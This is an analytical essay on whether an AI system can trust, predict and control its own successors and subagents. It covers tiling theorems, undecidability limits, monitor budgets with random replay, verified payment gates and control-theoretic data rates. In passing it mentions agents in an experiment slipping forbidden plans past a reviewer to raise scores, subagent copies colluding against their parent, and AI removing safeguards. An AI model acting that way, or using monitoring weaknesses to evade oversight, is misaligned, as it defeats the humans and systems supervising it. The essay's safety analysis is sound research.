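Here u is utility, and E is the expected value according to the agent's original beliefs. This is more realistic, but the agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button on two occasions and can't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it presses red on the other occasion, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green $2. It may therefore press red twice and get $5 instead of $10.

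Demski and colleagues' first result for UDT 1.0 assumes that such failures don't happen, and they criticise it for that reason. Their main theorem replaces this assumption with five others.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation. The response it fixes can't be another self-modification. |
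| Fine-Grained Fairness | A self-modifying action has the same expected utility as an action that looks identical from outside but changes nothing, given that the agent already makes the response the modification would have forced. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | For any two observations, the agent works out which pair of responses is best. It expects to do at least as well by leaving one response to that calculation as it would with the best specific pair. |
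| Action Coordination | For any two observations, the agent is certain that the best response to one of them, worked out alone, is also the best when it makes the best non-modifying response to the other. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it chooses every response by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it needn't know which response the rule will give. |

Under these assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose that on Monday the purchasing system considers rewriting itself so that on Friday it will reject any quote above $900 a tonne. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth exactly as much as leaving itself alone on Monday and still rejecting such quotes on Friday. That can't be worth more than the best Monday action combined with the best Friday action. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the system expects to do at least as well if its joint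 calculation chooses the Friday action. By Action Coordination, a calculation about Friday alone would choose the same action. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the system will run that calculation, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself.

The system reaches this conclusion without knowing what it will do on Friday, so the theorem respects the Vingean principle in that respect. But the result is narrow. It allows modifications the agent is indifferent to, and covers only changes to a single response. Demski and colleagues think they could relax this last restriction considerably, but not entirely. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

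### Whether the theorem assumes the difficulty away

*Logical omniscience* is the ability to know everything that follows from what one already knows. A logically omniscient agent could work out everything its successor would do, leaving nothing for Vingean reflection to explain. None of the five assumptions is called logical omniscience, but *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned and unreviewed manuscript that tries to extend the theorem, argues that the proof depends on it at four points.

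Demski and colleagues concede much of this about Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent needn't know which action its calculation will choose, but it must either know or overestimate how much that action will be worth. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The proof also requires the agent to have reliable expectations about its own expectations. They know of a framework that handles such self-reference without contradiction, but no real computer could run it.

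Under the theorem, therefore, the agent still doesn't know what its future moves will be, but it does know how good they will be. For trust, knowing how good they will be matters more. A parent that hands a negotiation to a subagent doesn't need to know what the subagent will say, but it does need to know whether the deal is likely to be good. The theorem assumes much of this knowledge, but the agent must still infer from its decision rule that its choices don't need overriding.

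*Tiling Without Omniscience* considers an agent that can be wrong about this value. If its estimate for the joint calculation may be up to $500 too low, and the other assumptions hold exactly, no modification can look more than $500 better than leaving things alone, because the proof does not amplify the error. The paper then argues that with enough learning, the average error falls to zero.

One version of that second step requires that the agent's choice in one situation carry no information about its choice in another. A different version drops this condition but requires the agent to keep trying every combination of responses, although less and less often. This would be a poor policy for a purchasing system that must never make certain payments. Rare and very expensive mistakes are also possible even when the average error is zero.

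Demski and colleagues would like to replace omniscience with logical induction, but it fits awkwardly with UDT, which relies on an agent's initial beliefs. In a logical inductor, those beliefs are close to arbitrary. They sketch further conditions that might solve this, which they present as conjectures.

### Whether anyone needs to solve this in advance

Christiano doubts that the problem deserves special attention. He thinks an agent considering whether to create a successor has to estimate how good the result would be, and that this estimate is like any other. If the agent shares our values and estimates things as well as people do, it won't systematically overrate or underrate its successor. He therefore expects that researchers will either solve the problem on the way to human-level AI or be able to leave it safely to such an AI.

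He also thinks self-trust should resemble our trust in wise colleagues, whose opinions are good evidence but can be wrong. If an agent learns that it gives a statement a 49 per cent probability, and also learns that the statement is true, it should believe the statement. People trust themselves as far as they have found themselves trustworthy, without an axiom that their beliefs are correct. An AI could do the same without the principle that Löb's theorem rules out.

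Some theorists worry that an AI with a faulty standard of proof would pass it on forever, because it would reject any successor that used a better one. Christiano replies that an effective reasoner will adopt whatever patterns of reasoning lead to accurate predictions. He also thinks ordinary engineering can provide high confidence in a successor, because earlier versions can monitor later ones and several supervisory systems are unlikely to fail at once. The most worrying kind of bug would have to change what a system is optimising while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended, and he thinks avoiding that kind is much easier than avoiding all bugs.

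Christiano adds that AI designers generally don't face an adversary searching for weak points. That claim is harder to defend after the experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in which agents sometimes tried to get forbidden plans past a reviewer, though they did so to raise their scores, not to sabotage a successor. His main argument also assumes an agent that already shares our values and has good judgment, so it can't help anyone decide whether a particular agent meets those conditions.

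Demski and colleagues think the research is useful for more than supervising successors. An AI that doesn't trust its own future decisions has a motive to change how it makes them, and may remove safeguards in the process. They think this matters even if developers believe they have made self-modification impossible. The same theory could help people decide when to trust an AI's decisions, and could describe an AI that trusts people, in the sense that it doesn't want to interfere when they try to modify it or shut it down. Tiling is also a test of rationality, because a decision theory that recommends switching to a different one is in some sense inconsistent. They acknowledge that their theorems are far from offering practical advice on any of this.

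Christiano's objection is strongest against the idea that researchers must work out in advance how an AI should assess its successors. It has less force when people are deciding whether to trust the AI itself, because they can't safely leave that decision to an AI they don't yet trust.

### From successors to many subagents

The Löbian obstacle is less serious for a parent system that keeps running alongside its subagents. The parent can ask for a proof with each risky action and check it before the action goes ahead, so it never has to trust proofs it hasn't seen. Checking a proof usually takes far less time than finding one. But this only works for properties precise enough to prove. A subagent could prove that a payment goes to an approved account, but it could hardly prove that a supplier will still be in business next year.

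The weakening proof systems also suit a hierarchy better than a succession. A parent that uses T₁₀ can approve 1,000 subagents that all use T₉, because the proof system weakens with each level, not with each additional subagent. Any workers those subagents start can use T₈. But two subagents that both use T₉ can't rely on each other's conclusions without seeing the proofs, so they would have to exchange proofs or go through the parent.

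Demski and colleagues' theorem leaves out time, so it can also apply to decisions that an agent's copies make simultaneously. If 1,000 copies share the same utility function, original beliefs and decision rule, the theory can treat them as one agent responding to 1,000 different observations. The red and green button problem then becomes a problem of coordination between copies. Suppose two copies would get a large discount by ordering from the same cheap supplier, but each expects the other to choose a more expensive one. Both may then choose the expensive supplier, even though neither has a bad goal. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring Action Coordination, which would have to hold for every pair of observations.

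Most designed subagents are not copies in this sense. A negotiator that cares only about price has a different utility function from its parent. The parent might well prefer to modify the negotiator if that were easy. If so, it doesn't trust the negotiator by Demski and colleagues' definition, and has to rely on monitoring and restricted permissions instead.

Like individual spending limits, proofs about individual subagents may not add up to a guarantee about the group. Even if each of 1,000 subagents correctly proved that its own order would fit in the warehouse, the parent would still need a rule covering all the orders together, such as requiring every subagent to reserve space before it buys.

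## What the limits of computation rule out

Löb's theorem limits what a parent system can prove about a successor that reasons in the same way, and other theorems limit what any program can work out about other programs. All these theorems have conditions that a parent system dealing with its own subagents often doesn't meet. Some writers nonetheless conclude from the theorems about programs that no AI could reliably predict its own parts.

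Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, distinguish *undecidable* problems from *intractable* ones. No program can give the right answer to every case of an undecidable problem, however long it runs. Some program could solve an intractable problem, but only with more time or memory than anyone will have. They conclude that undecidability rules out 100 per cent guarantees of security. A parent system could work without such a guarantee for most of what its subagents do, though perhaps not for a payment that could ruin the company.

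### A subagent that does the opposite

Suppose the purchasing system has a program, F, that takes the code of any subagent and the input it will receive, and always forecasts correctly whether it will accept an offer (1) or refuse it (0). Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, describe a program that would defeat F. Call it R. Given the code p of any subagent, R uses F to forecast what that subagent would do with its own code as input, and then does the opposite:

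R(p) = 1 if F(p, p) = 0

R(p) = 0 if F(p, p) = 1

When R is given its own code, p is R. R then accepts if F forecasts that it will refuse, and refuses if F forecasts that it will accept. F is wrong in both cases, so no program can do what we assumed F could do. A forecaster can avoid the mistake only by never giving an answer about R.

Logicians call this a diagonal argument. A similar one shows that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is the problem of deciding, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Nayakar and Srikanth also conclude that free will must involve something outside physics, but that claim is speculative and the argument about forecasts doesn't depend on it.

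R can defy the forecast only because it gets the forecast before it acts. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that nothing similar stops one agent, Alice, from predicting another, Bob, as long as she keeps her forecast from him until he has acted. She can still prove that she knew what he would do by sealing the forecast in an envelope that he opens afterwards. A parent system could likewise record its forecasts in a file that its subagents can't read.

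Hiding the forecast wouldn't be enough if R had its own copy of F and enough time to run it and still act, because R could then compute the forecast itself. Aaronson notes that Alice needs only a little more computing power than Bob, so a parent could use a forecaster that takes more computation than it allows any subagent. If the parent also hides its forecasts, the diagonal argument doesn't apply to them. The argument still applies when the parent forecasts its own decisions, because it can't hide those forecasts from itself.

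A parent may also reveal a forecast by acting on it. If it sends an auditor whenever it expects a negotiator to overpay, a negotiator that notices the auditor may bargain harder. The forecast would then be wrong, but the parent would have prevented the overpayment.

### Two systems that predict each other

The physicist David Wolpert has proved limits that don't depend on how powerful a computer is. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) shows that they hold even in a finite universe without chaos, and even for machines that can solve problems no ordinary computer can. Wolpert treats anything that predicts, observes, remembers or controls as an *inference device*. The device's set-up includes a yes-or-no question, which the device answers. It can infer a quantity if, for every value the quantity might have, some set-up guarantees a correct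 answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?"

No device can infer every quantity, a result that also appears in the earlier *Physical limits of inference* (2007). For example, a device can never infer its own answer. If someone asks it "Will your answer to this question be no?", both yes and no are wrong.

Two devices also cannot each infer the other's answer if any set-up of one can occur together with any set-up of the other. Suppose the parent system is asked whether a subagent will answer yes, while the subagent is asked whether the parent will answer no. The parent is right only if their answers match, and the subagent is right only if they differ, so at least one of them must be wrong.

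This means that a parent and its subagent can't both predict each other infallibly. The parent could still predict the subagent infallibly if the subagent couldn't do the same to the parent, which is the arrangement that would suit the parent anyway. However, *Physical limits of inference* adds that inference doesn't always pass along a chain. Even if a parent could infer what a supervisor will answer, and the supervisor could infer what a negotiator will do, the parent might not be able to infer what the negotiator will do.

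Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* also proves that nobody can build an infallible general-purpose control device, one that could set any feature of the outside world to any desired value. A parent system only needs to control certain features of its subagents' behaviour, and the theorem leaves open whether it can.

### Safety tests that work on every program

Writers on AI safety often cite a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

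Suppose the parent had a test that could tell whether any given program would ever pay an unapproved account. For any harmless program M, the parent could write a new program that runs M and then, if M finishes, pays an unapproved account. The new program is safe only if M never finishes, so the test would reveal whether M finishes. The parent could then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

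Alfonseca and colleagues used similar reasoning to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether running it will harm people. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites their theorem but points out that it holds only for arbitrary programs. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes their use of Rice's theorem. He argues that the theorem can't in general establish whether a trait such as being moral or contained is decidable for arbitrary machines, so these traits may be decidable.

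Even if Alfonseca and colleagues are right, a parent system doesn't have to judge every program, because it can limit itself to running those it can prove safe. Suppose it has 10,000 candidate negotiators and proves that 300 of them will never pay an unapproved account. Many of the other 9,700 may also be safe, but the parent can discard them all if one of the 300 is good enough at negotiating. Some compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run, similarly reject any program they can't show to be free of certain errors, including some that would have run correctly.

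Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, expresses the difficulty as a trilemma in which no verifier can be at once infallible, able to certify every safe system, and fast enough to use. The parent in this example gives up the ability to certify every safe system. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that Rice's theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's structure, such as whether its description has more than 100 states. A parent can therefore check that a subagent's code has no connection to the payment tool without predicting what the subagent will do.

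Choosing a program whose behavior can be proved is much harder when the subagent is a trained network, because training may not find a network that both does the job well and is easy to verify. Rice's theorem therefore matters more for unplanned subagents than for designed ones, although the real obstacle is that nobody chose the unplanned ones so that their behavior could be proved.

### Finite machines and machines that change

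Real computers have finite memory, so without outside input, a computer must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat the same steps. In principle, then, it is always possible to find out whether it will stop. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that the alignment of an arbitrary AI model is undecidable. They propose that AI systems should have architectures that guarantee alignment, including a guarantee that they always reach a final state.

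Gumbau Mezquita replies that this helps only with one fixed system at a time. Checking a single finite system is possible but can take too much computation to be practical, and a system that modifies itself could turn into any of countless others. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no program can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure.

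Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns checking a claim across finite structures of every size, but a parent system runs on hardware of a particular size. It can also check each new version of itself before adopting it, instead of certifying all possible versions in advance. The theorem doesn't rule out these checks, though they may be too slow to be practical.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no program can decide, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee, which is too strong. The purchasing system could change its bargaining tactics every week while a fixed program kept blocking payments to unapproved accounts. He would probably count this as a sacrifice, since he argues that every method of containment gives up some generality, speed or exactness,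 but it is a small one for a parent that only has to prevent certain payments.

He also argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI itself, and so would need its own supervisor. This argument resembles Ellen's regress of monitors and has a similar weakness, because a program that checks proofs can be far simpler than one that finds them.

### Whether a system can know how far ahead it can see

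A short paper, Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, applies such theorems to a system's knowledge of itself. Ganguly claims that an AI can't compute how far ahead its own forecasts will remain accurate, at least not for every chaotic environment. He begins with a standard formula for the time by which a forecast of such an environment must fail:

T = (1/λ) × ln(δ / Cε)

Here ε is the initial error, δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and C is a constant. If λ is 1 per day, C is 1, ε is one part in a million and δ is one part in a hundred, the forecast fails within about nine days.

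Ganguly then argues that finding exactly when the forecast first fails is like solving the halting problem, because the AI would have to check its forecasts at every future moment. But he only sketches a proof, and doesn't show how to turn a halting problem into a question about forecasts. His own formula also undermines the comparison, because it implies that the forecast must fail by time T. A search for the first failure can therefore stop at T, whereas the halting problem is hard because a search may go on forever.

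The sketch also cites Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. This doesn't rule out the system proving a particular claim about its forecasts. The same system can prove many claims about infinitely many cases, such as that the square of every even number is even.

Some version of Ganguly's claim may still be true. An environment could contain a computer running an arbitrary program and become less predictable if the program ever stopped. No AI could calculate its horizon in every such environment. But a parent system only needs a good estimate of its horizon for the markets and subagents it deals with, and the paper gives no reason to think that is impossible. Ganguly suggests that language models' mistakes in long chains of reasoning may reflect the same limits, but he calls this illustrative and offers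 no evidence.

### Trust based only on observation

A parent that can't prove anything about a subagent might watch it for a long time instead. Demski and Garrabrant use a simplified problem to show how little certainty this can give. Suppose we want a program that only prints 1, and printing 0 even once would be a catastrophe. We can't understand its code, so we can only watch what it prints.

Some programs of length L print 1 forever, and others print 1 for a while and then 0. Let BB(L) be the longest that any program in the second group takes to print its first 0. To be certain that a program of length L is safe, meaning that it never prints 0, we would have to watch it print BB(L) ones.

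BB(L) is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a program can compute. A program that could calculate BB(L) could tell whether any program of length L ever prints 0 by watching it for BB(L) steps, which would solve a version of the halting problem. The classic form of the function measures how long simple machines can run before they stop. Its values for machines with two, three, four and five internal states are 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps. The value for six states is greater than a tower of fifteen tens, each raised to the power of the next.

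Demski and Garrabrant show that the average case is no better. The number of programs of length L grows exponentially with L, so even if all but one were easy to judge, the average observation time would be about BB(L) divided by an exponential function of L, which still grows faster than any computable function.

Short programs deserve somewhat more trust because they have less room for a hidden exception. However, the time we must observe a program grows extremely quickly with its length. Allowing only programs that compute quickly doesn't help, since a slightly longer program can run much longer before it prints 0.

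The argument assumes an observer who can't understand the code, insists on certainty and has to trust the program forever. As Demski and Garrabrant say, the problem would be easy if we could examine the code. A parent can also shorten the time for which it has to trust a subagent. If it restarts a negotiator from the same saved state every morning, the negotiator can't count days to decide when to misbehave. The negotiator could still wait for an outside signal, such as a date in a supplier's email, so the parent would also have to consider its inputs.

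A parent that accepts a small risk could estimate a subagent's error rate statistically, but it would need a great many tests. If a subagent makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials, the parent can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. That rate would still allow 36,500 errors over the purchasing system's 36.5 million steps a year. Establishing a rate below one error a year would take about 110 million trials without a mistake, and even then the estimate would apply only to situations like those in the trials.

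Gumbau Mezquita proves a related result about self-modifying systems. For any limited set of checks that never rejects correct evidence, some sequence of modifications passes every time even though the system is unsafe throughout. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training or upgrades are likely to produce such a sequence, but the danger is greater if a subagent is looking for one.

### What forecasting costs

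Some parts of a parent system may be predictable in theory but take too much computation to predict in practice. The most general way to forecast a subagent is to run a copy of it with the same inputs, which takes about as much computation as the subagent does. Complexity theorists have proved that no general method can use much less. Aaronson gives the example of programs that take n² steps on an input of size n. One program can simulate all of them in about n^2.0001 steps, but no program can do so in significantly fewer than n².

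Some subagents may allow shortcuts. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time performs about a million additions, but anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can get the answer, 500,000,500,000, almost at once. A parent is more likely to know such shortcuts for subagents it designed.

Without shortcuts, the parent has to divide its computing budget between work and checking. If a monitor uses a share m of the budget, the subagents have the remaining 1 − m, and the monitor can replay this fraction of their work:

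m / (1 − m)

A monitor with 10 per cent of the budget can replay about 11 per cent of the work, and one with 25 per cent can replay a third. Replaying everything takes half the budget and leaves the monitor unchecked. Adding a second monitor to replay the first would leave a third of the budget for useful work, and the second monitor would still be unchecked.

A partial replay can still be useful if the subagents can't tell which steps the monitor will choose. If the monitor replays 11 per cent of steps at random, it has an 11 per cent chance of catching a subagent that misbehaves once, but just over a 90 per cent chance of catching one that misbehaves on 20 separate steps. Random replay therefore protects well against repeated misbehaviour but poorly against a single disastrous payment.

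The parent may not need a full forecast of the riskiest steps. If it runs a copy of a negotiator to see what payment the negotiator will make, running the original would just repeat the same computation. The parent could instead run the negotiator once and check the payment before releasing it. Checking may take much less computation than deciding what to pay, though judging a complicated contract could be nearly as hard as writing it.

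Control can also require less modelling than prediction. According to the *good regulator theorem*, which Brcic and Yampolskiy include in their survey, the simplest optimal regulator of a system must mirror the system's structure. But they point out that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. For example, a thermostat can keep a room comfortable without a model of how the air moves.

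A parent cannot avoid replaying a subagent by checking its response to every possible input in advance, unless the inputs are very short. An input of 300 bits, about 37 characters of ordinary text, has 2³⁰⁰ possible values, or roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰. A machine that checked a billion billion cases a second would need more than 10⁵⁴ times the age of the universe to check them all.

A proof can cover all these cases without checking each one. If a program pays only when an account number matches an entry on the approved list, we can see that it will never pay any other account, whatever else the message contains. Verification is intractable in the worst case because some programs have no structure that a proof could use, but not every program is hard to verify. Similarly, finding values that satisfy a complicated logical formula is hard in the worst case, but engineers regularly solve very large formulas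 when they check chip designs, because those formulas have a helpful structure. A parent that designs its own subagents can give them such structure too.

### Self-models that don't contradict themselves

Other researchers study how agents could predict themselves and one another consistently. If every agent tries to simulate all the others, each simulation must contain the other agents' simulations, and so on, so none ever finishes. Theorists avoid this with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that can consult the oracle. Given a program and a number, it reports whether the program's chance of producing a certain output is above or below that number. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

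Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain how this deals with the diagonal argument. Suppose a negotiator asks the oracle whether its own chance of accepting an offer is above 50 per cent, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong, because the negotiator would always refuse after a yes and always accept after a no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the negotiator's chance of accepting is exactly 50 per cent, which is the one case in which the oracle is allowed to answer at random. So there is a correct forecast even for a contrary subagent, although the parent still can't tell which choice the subagent will make.

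A reflective oracle isn't computable, so no one can build one exactly. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that a program can approximate one with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. But the program can't detect when its guesses have settled.

Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct agents that can learn to predict one another in any computable game. Over time, each agent comes close to the best response to the others' behavior. The proof requires all the agents to share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for agents in general, but suggest that it might be reasonable for subagents within a single mind. A parent system could create a rough equivalent by having all its subagents use the same forecasting service. The parent would still have to align them, because each subagent's best response depends on its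 own goal, not the parent's.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can use its own behavior as evidence about how similar agents will behave, including other copies of the same base model. In the paper's example, two copies of an AI choose separately whether to cooperate. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice has a reason to cooperate. This could help a parent's subagents work together without exchanging messages, whether for the parent or against it.

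### An agent that learns to predict itself

*AIXI*, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to simpler ones, and searches through all possible plans. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace the planning with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, learns a model of its own behaviour from its past actions. After a history h, it chooses the action a that maximises

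Q(h, a)

where Q is the reward it expects if it takes that action now and then behaves as its self-model predicts. Each choice improves slightly on what the self-model would have done, and the self-model then learns from the improvement.

Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's expected performance eventually matches AIXI's. When they tested practical approximations of both agents, the self-predicting version did better in three environments and equally well in two. These results are encouraging for the idea of a self-model, although the ideal agent is incomputable and the tests were small.

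The proof assumes that the possibilities in Self-AIXI's self-model include its own way of choosing, but Catt and colleagues gave no example in which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues supplied one using reflective oracles. Another assumption, about how well the agent judges actions it hasn't taken, has proved harder to justify. Wyeth (2025) complains in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that it practically amounts to assuming the conclusion.

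Wyeth illustrates the problem with an agent that wants to reach another island. It can swim well, but it isn't certain that it would choose to swim once in the water. It would rather stay than drown, so it may never jump in and never discover that it would have swum. Similarly, a purchasing system could reject a profitable ten-year contract because it doubted that its future subagents would make the deliveries, and never learn that they would have. Wyeth offered a theorem to show that enough self-trust solves the problem, but he has since marked it as broken.

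### Building from parts that someone has verified

A parent system can avoid many of these problems by using parts whose important properties it has proved. Melo and colleagues' requirement that an AI always reach a final state is one of the easiest to satisfy, because the parent can stop every subagent after, say, 10,000 steps. The parent can then find out what a subagent would do with a particular input by running it for at most that many steps. Guaranteed halting isn't enough for safety, since a subagent could make a ruinous payment in three steps and then stop.

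Engineers use *formal verification* to prove properties of ordinary software. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. Verifying a language model with billions of parameters this way would be far harder, and it isn't clear what the specification would be.

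But a proof about the whole system may need only a few facts about its most complicated part. Suppose a language model negotiates with suppliers and can request payments only through a small gate program. Engineers prove that the gate pays only approved accounts and never more than $50,000 a day in total. They also prove that no other part of the system can reach the bank. These proofs guarantee that the company never pays out more than $50,000 a day, whatever the language model does and however many subagents send requests.

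The guarantee still depends on the hardware working properly and on the list containing only honest suppliers. It also covers only payments, not the promises a negotiator might make in its messages. To block harmful promises, the engineers would need a second gate and a definition of "harmful" precise enough for a program to check.

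## Whether errors among many parts build up or can be corrected

A proof about a payment gate doesn't cover most of what the purchasing system's subagents do. For the rest, the parent has to notice and correct mistakes as they happen. Landry and Ellen think no system can do this well enough forever. Whether they are right depends on how fast errors grow compared with how fast the parent can correct them. Mathematicians and engineers have worked out parts of that comparison quite precisely.

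### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Better measurement does little to extend a forecast in a chaotic system, because in the formula that Ganguly starts from, the time a forecast lasts depends on the logarithm of the initial error. In the earlier example, where the growth rate λ was 1 per day, that time was about nine days. Measuring the starting conditions a million times more accurately would add ln(1,000,000)/λ, or 13.8 days. To forecast ten times as far ahead, the parent would need measurements 10³⁶ times more accurate. So where the world is chaotic, even a superintelligent AI would not foresee many effects of its actions.

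An average can be predictable even when the individual values aren't, as with the pressure of a gas. Suppose 1,000 negotiators each place an order, and each price typically differs from the parent's forecast by $1,000. If the differences are independent, they largely cancel out, and the average price typically differs from the forecast by only about $32.

The errors cancel much less if the negotiators share a cause of error, such as a base model with a wrong estimate of the market. If a shared cause accounts for a tenth of the variance in each price, the average will typically be off by about $318, and adding more negotiators will hardly reduce that error.

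An average can also be steady and wrong. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a paper on simulating societies with language models, distinguishes errors that grow in proportion to their cause, errors that explode, and errors that shrink toward a fixed bias. In the last case, the simulated people gradually converge on the base model's default opinions. Tests for instability miss this because nothing diverges. Likewise, a parent's negotiators could all settle on the same mistaken idea of a fair price, and the parent could be reassured by how consistent their prices were.

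### How much correction control requires

A parent that can correct its subagents as it goes doesn't need long forecasts. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things, asked how many different responses a regulator needs. He measured the *variety* of something by the number of states an observer can distinguish, or by the base-2 logarithm of that number, which gives the variety in bits. His law of requisite variety is then

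variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Suppose eight different things can go wrong with a delivery, and the parent has only two responses. The disturbances have 3 bits of variety and the responses have 1, so the outcomes have at least 2 bits, which means at least four different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the parent will sometimes fail no matter how well it chooses.

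The law assumes that different disturbances need different responses, but often they don't. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online introduction, describes a bacterium that needs only two actions, making more random movements or fewer, to find food and avoid poisons. A payment gate also needs only two responses, paying or refusing.

Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, related his law to a theorem by Claude Shannon about how much noise a correction channel can remove. Control theorists have since worked out the *data-rate theorem*, which gives the amount of information a controller needs per unit of time. The theorem is easiest to understand with an error that doubles at every step.

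Suppose a negotiator's overspending doubles each hour if nobody intervenes, and the parent knows the amount only to within a range of $1,000. An hour later, the range is $2,000 wide. With one bit of information, the parent can learn which half of the range contains the true figure, which brings its uncertainty back to $1,000, and then adjust the budget to compensate. With less than one bit per hour, the uncertainty would grow without limit, while slightly more than one bit is enough for the parent to absorb new disturbances as well.

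For a linear system, in which effects are proportional to their causes, *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) gives the general condition as

R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|

R is the number of bits per step that reach the controller. Each λᵢ is the factor by which one kind of error grows in a step, and the sum includes only factors greater than 1 because errors that shrink on their own require no information to control. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) proves a related limit for sensors, whose observations must carry information about the growing errors at least as fast as those errors grow. Neither condition depends on how far ahead the controller can forecast.

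Real systems need a margin above this minimum, partly because corrections can get lost. If an error doubles whenever a correction fails to arrive, its square quadruples, so the average squared error stays bounded only if fewer than a quarter of corrections get lost. *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels* (Okano and Ishii, 2012) combines such losses with uncertainty about how the system behaves. A parent faces both problems if some of its corrections get lost and it doesn't know exactly how fast its subagents' errors grow.

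Random noise in the channel is more worrying. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that if noise can always garble a message, however the sender encodes it, large deviations become rarer only as a power of their size. For example, deviations ten times as large might be only 100 times rarer, whereas under a normal distribution they could be too rare ever to be seen. A parent could therefore keep its subagents' average error small and still occasionally have an enormous one. This is a good reason to put a hard limit on payments as well as correcting overspending.

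### What it would mean to need more control than is possible

The theorem shows how to make Landry and Ellen's fifth step precise, though nobody has done so. Someone would have to list the ways in which an AI's parts can drift from its goals, measure how fast each kind of drift grows, and show that the sum of the logarithms of these growth rates exceeds the rate at which the AI can learn about its own parts.

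For the purchasing system, the amount of information needed looks manageable. If each of the 1,000 subagents can go wrong in ten independent ways, and each kind of error doubles daily, the parent needs just over 10,000 bits a day to correct them, which is less than a page of text. If the errors doubled at each of a subagent's 100 daily steps, the parent would need about a million bits a day, or roughly 20,000 words, which is still far less than computers routinely exchange in a second.

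The theorem also weakens Ellen's argument that interactions among parts multiply faster than an AI can supervise them. A linear system described by 10,000 numbers has at most 10,000 independent ways to become unstable, however many pairs and groups interact. The second part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that each of these unstable modes has its own requirement that the channel must meet. Doubling the number of subagents roughly quadruples the number of pairs but only doubles the possible number of modes. Interactions can make each mode grow faster, but doubling a mode's growth factor adds only one bit per step to what the channel must carry.

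Most subagents aren't linear, so these figures have limited application. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes that in a nonlinear system, holding the state near a point, keeping it within a region and stabilising it from any starting point are fundamentally different problems. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* notes that a machine can follow the wrong path after a fault and still be predictable. Still, anyone who claims that control is impossible in the nonlinear case needs to show a comparable threshold.

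Supporters of substrate needs convergence would object that ten variables per subagent leave out almost everything. In an online discussion, *Forrest Landry on Jim Rutt show*, a defender of the theory argues that an AI would have to track physical side effects across more than a hundred layers of hardware and software. But engineers design digital circuits so that most of these effects shrink. A transistor's voltage may be slightly too high, but the next circuit still reads it as a 1 and passes on a clean signal, so such errors don't add to the sum. The theory is right only if there are physical side effects that grow and, as they grow, push the AI away from its goals.

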